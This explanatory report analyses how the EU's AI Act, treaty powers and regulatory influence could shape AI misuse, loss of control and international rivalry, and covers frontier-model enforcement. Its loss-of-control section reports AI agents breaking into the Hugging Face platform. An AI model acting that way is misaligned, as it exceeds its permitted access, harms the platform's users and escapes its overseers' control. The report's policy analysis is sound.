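# How EU influence on international AI treaties, technical standards and geopolitics could affect AI risk

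## What the EU can decide and how that could change AI risk

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states that make some of their laws together. Since 2024 those laws have included the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the EU. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but the EU chose binding rules. It also negotiates treaties, helps write technical standards and bargains with other powers over trade and technology. It has good reason to look abroad, because most of the companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest level of capability at a given date) are based in the United States or China, and an attack or accident that starts with one of their models can still reach Europe.

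### Three kinds of AI risk

Misuse is intentional harm. *Risk without borders*, by the Madrid think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, defines it as the use of AI capabilities to compromise the security of individuals, groups or society, and lists nine kinds, including bioweapons, cyberattack, fraud, disinformation and state surveillance. The most serious cases are those where a model gives a few people capabilities that used to require a large organisation, such as expert help with a pathogen.

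Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending it. The known cases have so far been limited. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has since warned that such incidents often cross borders and will probably recur. Loss of control can overlap with misuse. Elcano classifies the deliberate release of an autonomous system with destructive goals as misuse, though the result may be a system that nobody can stop.

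Rivalry between states, and between the companies they host, causes conflict and haste. A developer that fears falling behind may release a model before testing it properly. A government with the same fear may sabotage a rival's computing centres, or hand military decisions to software it does not understand. Elcano argues that the contest for AI leadership already crowds out safety work, citing the American AI Action Plan of 2025 and China's aim of leading the field by 2030. The institute infers this from policy documents and from how little attention safety initiatives received; it did not measure how much testing any developer skipped. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report in which officials in Brussels also warn that fierce competition is driving the release of powerful models without enough safety testing.

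The same measure can reduce misuse but increase haste, or the reverse. If governments share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, more of them can spot a model that evades its developer's control, but more people also learn how such a model could help an attacker. A claim that a measure "reduces AI risk" is therefore too vague to judge unless it specifies which hazard.

### Who decides what

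The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, then amend the proposal, and both must agree. The AI Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to June 2024. But its first large amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "AI omnibus", went from proposal to adoption in under eight months and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

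The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. With some exceptions, such as for critical infrastructure, the omnibus also put it in sole charge of AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

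The EU has modest resources for enforcing the AI Act relative to its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a panel of 60 independent experts supports it (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

Member states supervise most other AI systems. They also keep powers that an ordinary EU law cannot take away. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, makes national security the sole responsibility of each state, so the AI Act excludes military uses. States run their own diplomacy too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in 2026 Finland and non-member Norway led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backed.

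Newcomers often confuse the EU with the Council of Europe. The latter is a separate organisation of 46 states with its seat in Strasbourg, whose members include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey as well as all 27 EU states. It runs the European Court of Human Rights, and it produced the Framework Convention, a 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU could not write that text by its own vote. It had to persuade other governments, and Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists those talks among the ways in which the EU tries to influence conduct abroad, apart from the direct reach of its own law. (The European Council, to add to the muddle, is an EU body: the heads of state or government, who set political direction and pass no laws.)

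### How the EU makes a treaty

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, lets the EU make an agreement with outside states or organisations in any of four cases: the founding treaties provide for the agreement, it is necessary to achieve one of their objectives, a binding EU law provides for it, or it is likely to affect common EU rules or alter their scope. Agreements that the EU concludes bind both its institutions and its member states.

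Article 3(2) of the same treaty makes this power exclusive in certain cases, which means member states may not conclude such an agreement on their own. The most important case for AI is an agreement that may affect common EU rules. The AI Act is a large body of such rules, so very probably only the EU could conclude a treaty on commercial AI, at least where the treaty and the Act overlap. If parts of a treaty lie outside the EU's powers, the member states must also join as parties. Lawyers call this a mixed agreement, and it requires up to 27 national ratifications.

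Article 218, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), lays down the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends opening talks. Where the subject is wholly or mainly foreign and security policy, the High Representative, who runs EU diplomacy, does so instead. The Council then authorises the talks, names the negotiator and may issue directives. This is the mandate.
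2. The negotiator, usually the Commission, conducts the talks. The Council may appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult, and Parliament has a right to full information at every stage.
3. The Council authorises the signature and, if necessary, provisional application before the agreement enters into force.
4. Parliament gives or refuses its consent, if the agreement covers a field in which it makes law jointly with the Council. AI rules for the EU market are such a field. In most others Parliament only delivers an opinion, and on agreements purely about foreign and security policy it has no vote.
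5. The Council adopts the decision that concludes the agreement and binds the EU.

Any member state or any of the three institutions can also ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise those treaties.

The Council mostly decides by qualified majority, as the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council* explains. This usually requires 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The general rule for foreign and security policy is unanimity, because governments have never accepted that a majority might commit them on war, alliances and defence. Unanimity can be hard to reach even when each government is very likely to agree. If each of 27 governments had a 98% chance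 of agreeing to a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all would agree is 0.98 to the power of 27, or about 58%. Real governments bargain and copy each other, so this figure is only an illustration.

An AI treaty's chance of success depends largely on its subject matter. A treaty on safety tests for commercial models can pass with a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's consent. If it also limits military systems, or allows inspections of sites that a state uses for its own security, any single government can veto it. Article 218 also lets the Council, when it concludes an agreement, authorise the negotiator to approve later changes by a simplified procedure. A treaty with a capability threshold (a stated level of model ability at which extra safeguards or consultations begin) would need a procedure like this because AI changes quickly.

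Much of what the EU does abroad needs no treaty. Virkkunen has said that the EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Members of these forums can agree on a declaration quickly, but every signatory is free to ignore it.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: nine practices that the Act bans, among them social scoring and harmful manipulation.
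- High risk: uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or steering a surgical robot. Providers have to manage the risks and arrange human oversight.
- Limited risk: systems such as chatbots, which must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and generators of synthetic images or text, whose output must carry a mark.
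- Minimal risk: everything else, on which the Act places next to no duties.

General-purpose AI models fall outside this scale, and separate rules apply to them. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their providers must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Providers can follow a 2025 Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply.

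The Act uses training compute as a first filter to identify these models. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a computer. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before its training ends, but compute is a poor proxy for danger because better methods yield the same ability from less of it. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six, so it is one of the quickest ways for the EU to alter the legal duties of developers in California or Hangzhou.

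Those developers fall under the Act because it covers anyone, wherever they are based, who places AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output used in the EU, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *EU AI Act* (2026). The Act's reach is limited because a company can keep a model out of Europe. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come to market. This exclusion leaves a gap in addressing loss of control, because an unreleased model can also do damage.

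The Act covers the three risks unevenly. Elcano compared the Act with its own list of nine kinds of misuse and found that the Act does not directly cover four (bioweapons and chemical threats, deliberately released rogue systems, autonomous weapons, concentration of power), partly covers another four, and has extensive rules only on state surveillance. The omnibus has since addressed one of Elcano's criticisms by banning AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Elcano also seems too harsh in calling the coverage of bioweapons incidental because it comes from the systemic-risk duties. Those duties bind the companies whose models could help most with a weapon, and the European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers these companies must address. The Act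 does not deal with rivalry between states as such.

The table gives the dates of application as of early December 2026, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
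| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

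The omnibus moved the last two dates back by sixteen and twelve months, respectively. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready. Parliament and the Council could still amend them again. The duties on the most capable models, the ones that matter most for misuse and loss of control, already apply.

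### Four questions to ask of any EU action

An EU rule, treaty or export decision lowers AI risk only through a chain of events, and a break anywhere in the chain leaves the risk where it was. Four questions cover it:

1. Does the EU act, meaning that it adopts the measure and carries it out?
2. Does someone abroad change their conduct because of it?
3. Does that change lower a particular hazard, and by how much?
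4. What is lost elsewhere?

An example with assumed numbers shows how the answers combine. Suppose the EU is considering a rule requiring developers to test models for a dangerous ability before release. The chance that it adopts and enforces the rule is 0.6. If it does, the chance that developers run the tests worldwide, rather than only on what they sell in Europe, is 0.5. If they do, serious incidents fall by 10%. The expected reduction is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 10%, or 3%.

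The 0.5 must represent a change that the EU caused. If there was a 0.2 chance that developers would have run the same tests anyway, only 0.3 can be credited to the rule, and the expected reduction falls to 1.8%. The numbers also depend on each other. Companies are most willing to adopt worldwide whatever costs them least, and cheap tests may well prevent the fewest incidents, so the adoption rate of an easy rule should not be paired with the benefit of a demanding one. A count of incidents also gives a leaked database the same weight as an engineered epidemic, which is why the question about the hazard is limited to a particular one.

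A side effect could reverse this result. Suppose that, if the EU adopts the rule, there is a 0.2 chance that another government retaliates by ending its cooperation on safety testing, which would raise serious incidents by 30%. The expected increase is 0.6 × 0.2 × 30%, or 3.6%. This exceeds the 3% reduction, so the rule now raises expected incidents by about 0.6%. Retaliation is unlikely, but it outweighs the benefit because its effect, if it happened, would be three times as large. (Adding the two effects is a simplification. If they are independent and multiply, the net increase is nearer 0.4%.)

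The expected benefit and the expected harm are both multiplied by the chance of adoption, so raising that chance from 0.6 to 0.9 would only increase the net harm. Anyone lobbying for a measure should therefore work out whether it would do more good than harm before trying to make its adoption more likely. If the harm starts with the announcement, as it can when a trading partner responds to a proposal with threats, it occurs whether or not the EU adopts the rule. A 0.1 chance of that same 30% rise is then enough to cancel the whole 3% gain.

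## Getting companies and legislators abroad to follow EU rules

EU rules can spread abroad without a treaty. A company that has changed a product for its European customers may find it easiest to sell the changed product everywhere, and a foreign parliament may borrow the European text in its own law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Lawyers call the spread through companies' choices de facto and the spread through foreign laws de jure. Both differ from the AI Act's direct reach. An American developer that tests a model to sell it in Germany is complying with the Act. The Brussels effect begins when the developer gives customers in Texas or Kenya the same tested model, although no law there requires the testing.

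The best-known case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, which gives Europeans the right to erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users both rights, so even here about four in ten did not.

### Five conditions, applied to a frontier developer

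Bradford expects the Brussels effect where the EU market is large, the EU can write and enforce good rules, those rules are stricter than the rules elsewhere, and companies can neither avoid them by moving nor easily sell different versions of a product in different markets.

The EU accounts for 15% or more of the world AI market, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, which makes it large enough to be worth staying in. Training a frontier model costs the same whether or not the developer sells it in Europe, so leaving would lose revenue without saving much. But because up to 85% of the market is elsewhere, developers have a good reason not to make their products slower or more restrictive for everyone to comply with EU rules.

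Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. It includes the expertise to write workable rules, consistency across 27 member states and the means to punish breaches. Enforcement of the GDPR depended heavily on Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters. A 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The AI Office avoids this bottleneck for general-purpose models, but its evaluation unit is so small that the office could become a bottleneck itself.

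EU rules won't change what a company does if it already meets tougher ones at home. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, found the AI Act stricter than foreign practice in only a few areas, including general-purpose models with systemic risk. California has since regulated frontier developers too, and its law goes further than the EU's on models that a company uses only internally.

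The condition that targets cannot move holds fairly well. A developer cannot escape the Act by moving its offices from Paris to San Francisco, because the Act applies wherever the developer is based. Almada and Radu add that developers have little room to argue their way out of the systemic-risk category, since a model falls into it by passing a compute threshold or by Commission decision, whereas the provider of a recruitment tool can sometimes declare its own product not to be high-risk. Customers outside Europe can move more easily. If the EU version of a model refuses more requests, a buyer in Jakarta can switch to a competitor.

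The theory is weakest on whether companies will split a product by country. A frontier developer usually serves one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to the whole world. But it can cheaply check a customer's location and then block access, switch off a feature or add a filter for that country alone, and whether it does so depends on the rule.

### One version, two versions or none

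Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn €6 billion in its first year, including €1 billion in the EU, before the cost of complying with EU rules. Complying costs €100 million for staff, tests and documents, however many customers the developer has. Giving everyone the EU version costs another €70 million, partly in running costs and partly because some customers elsewhere prefer a rival's less restricted model. Keeping two versions instead costs €500 million if the rule affects training, because the developer must train a second model, but €10 million if the rule affects only a filter or a setting.

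| Choice | Profit under a rule on training (€ million) | Profit under a rule on settings (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One global version | 6,000 − 100 − 70 = 5,830 | 6,000 − 100 − 70 = 5,830 |
| Separate EU version | 6,000 − 100 − 500 = 5,400 | 6,000 − 100 − 10 = 5,890 |
| No EU release | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The developer applies the training rule worldwide and the settings rule only in Europe. Leaving Europe pays only if the €100 million rises above €930 million for the training rule, or €990 million for the settings rule. The developer would also stop applying the training rule worldwide if it made the model much less attractive abroad. Once applying it worldwide costs more than €500 million, a tenth of what the developer earns outside the EU, two models are cheaper than one.

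Siegmann and Anderljung call it forking when a developer makes a separate version of its product for the EU, and they distinguish early forks from late ones. A rule about training data or robustness can force the developer to fork near the start of development, after which it pays for nearly everything twice. If the rule only requires a notice telling users they are talking to a machine, the developer can add it at the very end and show it only to European visitors. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

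Duties to test models have effects outside the EU because a company cannot confine what it learns to one market. If tests for the EU reveal that a model helps with cyberattacks, the developer also knows this about the model it sells in Ohio, and an American court could later ask why it did nothing there. The developer can also reuse its documents in other markets at little cost. Siegmann and Anderljung point out, though, that fear of liability abroad could instead lead a company to make a distinct European product whose faults reveal little about its other products. Duties to protect weights against theft should have the most effect abroad, since the weights need protection wherever the developer stores them.

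Companies are least likely to follow EU requirements abroad when the work of complying grows with the number of users. Human oversight and post-release monitoring, for example, need staff for each additional market. Siegmann and Anderljung compare both to content moderation, for which Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 people, according to a 2021 estimate.

Whether a safeguard also applies abroad matters particularly for misuse. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens can sit outside the model, so a developer could run it only for European users. An attacker could then use the unfiltered version from abroad, possibly against a European target. EU officials who want to protect Europeans therefore have reason to prefer duties that apply to the model itself, such as testing what it can do without its filters. Rules on how to train a model would be even more likely to take effect abroad,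 but training methods change quickly and legislators could easily mandate the wrong one.

The developer also has a cheaper option than any in the table, which is to delay the launch only in the EU. Suppose the EU requires tests that take a month, and that the model earns its €6 billion evenly over the year. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost €500 million, compared with about €83 million for delaying it only in the EU. The developer will probably launch elsewhere first, unless it wants to run the tests before launching anyway, so the rest of the world will get the model before the test results are available.

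### Delays and withheld releases

Companies have delayed AI products in the EU or withheld parts of them. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and brought them to iPhones there the following spring. Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under a licence that denied EU-based companies and individuals the right to use the versions that can read images.

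These cases show that splitting the market by release date or by feature is practical. They don't show the effects of the AI Act's duties on frontier models, because those duties did not yet apply. Google's case concerned privacy law and Apple's concerned competition law, while Meta complained of unpredictable European regulation in general during a dispute over the use of Europeans' data for training.

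Meta's case also shows that withholding an open-weight model from Europe does not protect Europe from its misuse. The licence kept law-abiding European firms from using the model, but anyone could download the weights elsewhere and pass them on.

### The forecasts of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung made a prediction for each type of rule, based on the Commission's 2021 draft. They thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices, because manufacturers tend to make one product for the world and a second version could require rerunning expensive safety studies. They were unsure about software that hires and manages workers. They expected little effect for credit scoring and policing, because those markets are mostly national. The draft did not cover general-purpose models, but they expected some effect there if the final law covered them and compliance required changes to training.

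Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He expected manufacturers to follow the product rules worldwide because a second production line is expensive, but he also expected foreign companies and governments to help shape those rules through standards bodies. Software is easier to vary, though LinkedIn would probably still apply EU rules everywhere because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client would follow EU rules only where it had to.

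Engler thought most websites would show chatbot notices globally, since companies wouldn't build a second chatbot just to avoid one line of text. Siegmann and Anderljung were less confident, because companies could also easily show that line only to Europeans.

Most of these predictions cannot be checked yet. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so no company has yet had to decide how widely to apply them. The Act now covers general-purpose models, which meets one of Siegmann and Anderljung's two conditions, but it remains unclear whether compliance changes how models are trained. Their political forecasts are a little easier to judge. They thought a stricter federal law in the United States was unlikely, but that EU ideas might enter through individual states, especially California. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules, whereas Almada finds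 that China has largely taken its own approach.

### Citing the Act and following it

The broadest evidence on companies is a mid-2026 analysis of 2,973 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters. The data come from the foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 11 sectors and combines public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

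Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13% of the companies sampled had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That works out to about 96 companies based outside the EU, or 3% of the sample. Of these, 35% were American, more than from any other country, and nearly 40% were information technology firms.

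Hajdari presents these 96 or so as companies with no legal obligation to follow the Act. A foreign address doesn't establish that, because the Act applies directly to some companies outside the EU, as her article also notes. Foreign companies may also cite the Act less readily than European ones, even though they make up 47% of the companies that cite it. If 80% of the sample were based outside the EU, for instance, only about 4% of the foreign companies would cite it, against 18% of the European ones.

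Companies' practices lag well behind their references to the Act. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters, citing an earlier report on the same initiative, adds that 72% carried out no AI impact assessment. Foreign companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This may only be because the foreign companies that mention a European law are large multinationals with compliance departments. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* treats the study as a sign that the effect is alive, but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact".

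None of these measures concerns dangerous capabilities. Excellent board oversight of recruitment software, for example, is not evidence of how a company handles misuse or loss of control. Better evidence would be a frontier developer changing its tests or security because of the EU and then applying the change everywhere. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with elements of the Code of Practice, but they did so to keep access to the European market, and some had safety procedures before the Code existed.

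Even where the Act binds developers directly, compliance is patchy. Outsiders can check one of its requirements, a public summary of training content. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. A developer that has not met an EU duty for its European customers is unlikely to be meeting it for customers elsewhere.

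### What foreign legislators took and refused

Siegmann and Anderljung identify four reasons why foreign legislators might adopt EU-style rules. They may think the rules are good, the EU may have argued for them in international bodies, companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, or the EU may reward countries that adopt them or penalize those that don't. The GDPR offered a strong reward by letting countries with similar protection receive European data more freely, but the AI Act offers nothing comparable. Companies often lobby for other jurisdictions to adopt American and Californian rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU precedent, a voluntary scheme for environmental management, so the EU has to rely mostly on persuasion.

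The EU has persuaded few governments to adopt the whole AI Act. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington found in 2025 that only Peru had passed similar laws, and that analysts doubted Peru could enforce them. CEPA also listed Canada and Brazil as drafting similar laws, but Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Britain, Australia, Singapore and Switzerland preferred lighter or more specialised rules. CEPA blames the Act's complexity, its high costs before a product reaches the market, and the EU's decision to legislate before international talks had produced a common approach.

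The six laws below show a more mixed picture.

| Law | Shared with the AI Act | Left out or changed | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses; labels on AI-generated content | No bans or compulsory outside audits; fines of at most ₩30 million (about €21,000) | In force since January 2026 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Risk levels; banned uses | More emphasis on individual rights; some high-risk rules softened | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; still before the lower house at the end of 2025 |
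| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Risk levels; conformity checks for high-risk systems | Three risk levels; more state support for industry | In force since March 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | General aims such as safety and transparency | No risk levels, bans or fines | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers | No rules for high-risk uses; no power for the state to evaluate models | In force since January 2026 |
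| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 |

Brazil and Vietnam adopted the Act's basic structure, in which the rules for a system depend on how it is used. South Korea kept the language of risk but dropped most of the checks before release, and added tax breaks and research funds to build up its own AI industry. Japan rejected the Act's approach altogether. Its government can investigate and advise companies but cannot fine them.

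Unlike Brazil, the two American states left out the Act's long list of high-risk uses and legislated only on the most capable models, the part of the Act that matters most for severe misuse and loss of control. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Because of the AI Act's gap on unreleased models, they may not have to give the EU the same information.

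CEPA's verdict therefore holds for the Act as a whole but less well for its rules on frontier models, because California and New York have adopted similar duties. It is hard to say how much credit the EU deserves for those duties, since the EU and California could both have drawn on earlier sources. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before EU negotiators had agreed on theirs, and by then several developers had published their own safety frameworks.

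### Two deeper objections

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, would expect shared sources of this kind. He argues that mutual learning describes the process better than a Brussels effect. Governments face the same uncertain problem, try different instruments, watch each other's results and copy selectively. The EU could build on decades of privacy law when it wrote the GDPR, but nobody yet knows which rules work for AI. Crum also observes that the Act mainly prescribes procedures, such as assessing and documenting risks, and leaves their content for later. It also contains two rival methods, decentralised supervision for most uses and central supervision for models. Other countries would find it hard to copy a law that leaves so much undecided.

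Part of Crum's case is that customers can swap one AI application for another and providers can tailor applications to each country, so it is easy to sell different versions in different markets. This is convincing for a hiring tool but much less so for the model it runs on. Almada and Radu note that only a few companies can afford to train general-purpose models and that many smaller providers build on them, so a change to one model reaches every product that depends on it. Crum also says that the Act is completely silent on existential threats. That is too strong, because the Act's systemic-risk duties extend to loss of control.

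Crum's account of legislation fits the record better. Almada points out that the EU itself took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If Crum is right, the EU will gain more influence by publishing evidence about which duties prevent harm than by insisting on the text of its AI Act, and it should also copy good ideas from elsewhere, such as California's duty on internal models. Almada also mentions training foreign regulators and helping to build their institutions, which does not require other countries to imitate the Act.

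Almada and Radu worry instead that the AI Act could do damage if it succeeds in spreading abroad. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the internal market and wrote it as a product safety law. Such laws treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a faulty lift but poorly when harm to people's rights is hard to measure or builds up from many small wrongs. Companies abroad may still assume that a product that meets the EU's requirements respects people's rights, and a government short of experts may copy the law, including its gaps.

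Laws abroad so far offer little evidence for this fear. None of the six laws in the table copies the Act wholesale, and Brazil's bill strengthens the protection of rights. Almada and Radu thought the danger was greater with companies than with parliaments. But their argument also applies to the gravest risks, whose probabilities are even harder to estimate. Nobody has a record of engineered epidemics from which to calculate the chance that a model will help cause one, so a foreign law that required such a number would encourage false precision.

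Countries that copy an EU rule can also be left with it after the EU has abandoned it. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, but a country that had written 10^25 FLOP into a statute would need to pass a new one. Until it did, its officials would be supervising the wrong models. The EU could reduce this risk by encouraging other countries to copy its method of revising the threshold along with the number.

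## Enforcing EU rules on AI developers based elsewhere

A developer in California can spread an EU rule to the rest of the world only if it first follows the rule in Europe. Its decision to comply depends partly on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. The developer in the earlier example earns €6 billion a year, including €1 billion in the EU, and would spend €100 million on complying. The AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this developer risks a fine of at most €180 million. If it cared only about money and a fine were the only penalty, it would comply only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 56%. Losing the EU market for a year would cost it €1 billion, so a 10% chance of that would be enough to make it comply.

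Real developers also care about their reputation, lawsuits and, to varying degrees, safety. Still, the Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger threat than the fine, and neither has much effect on a company that doesn't expect the Commission to use it. Legislators abroad who might copy the law also have reason to watch whether the Commission uses these powers, because nobody had enforced the law's duties on frontier developers before August 2026.

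### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the AI Act sets out the duties for companies that provide models with systemic risk. They must assess risks, report incidents, maintain security, and test their models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The article covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, but it doesn't specify how to meet any of these duties. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out that this leaves companies unsure whether they comply and regulators unsure whether the companies are doing enough.

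The Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted, is meant to settle this. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. They must write a safety framework and then take these steps for each model:

- Risk identification. The company examines four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other large-scale risks particular to the model.
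- Acceptance criteria. It defines levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and states which levels it will accept. If a model exceeds them, the company must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.
- Evaluation. Its tests must be thorough enough to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it tools and switching off its refusals.
- Security. It protects the weights against theft, both by outsiders such as criminal groups and by its own staff.
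- Outside assessment. Independent evaluators also test the model, unless it is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The company sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, but doesn't need the office's approval to release it. The acceptance criteria seem the easiest of the five steps to abuse, because each company writes its own. A developer that sets a generous limit for cyber offence can pass its own test with a model that a stricter competitor would hold back. The AI Office can object, but only if its staff understand the evaluations well enough to challenge them.

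### Who signed

The European Commission's list from September 2026 names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No major Chinese developer is on the list.

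Refusing to sign a code of practice doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that supports an EU law) must demonstrate another adequate way of complying for the Commission to assess. A company that doesn't sign gives up legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

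For addressing misuse and loss of control, xAI's partial signature is nearly as useful as a full one, because xAI accepted the chapter that covers those dangers. Meta and the Chinese developers are harder for the AI Office to supervise, because judging each company's own method takes more work than checking a signatory against a common text.

### From an information request to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use the following powers, most of them through the AI Office.

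1. It can request documents and information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* distinguishes a simple request from one that the Commission makes by formal decision. In either case a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.
2. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the panel of independent experts that supports the AI Office can trigger both requests and evaluations.
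3. It can request corrective measures, such as better safeguards. If the company offers commitments that address the problem, the Commission can make them binding and leave it at that.
4. It can require the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. It can impose a fine for a breach of the duties, or for refusing information, access or a corrective measure. The breach must be intentional or negligent.

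The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that for an evaluation, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model. It can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the developer could see which tests the evaluators run and prepare its next model for them. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, after checking for ties to the developer or its competitors.

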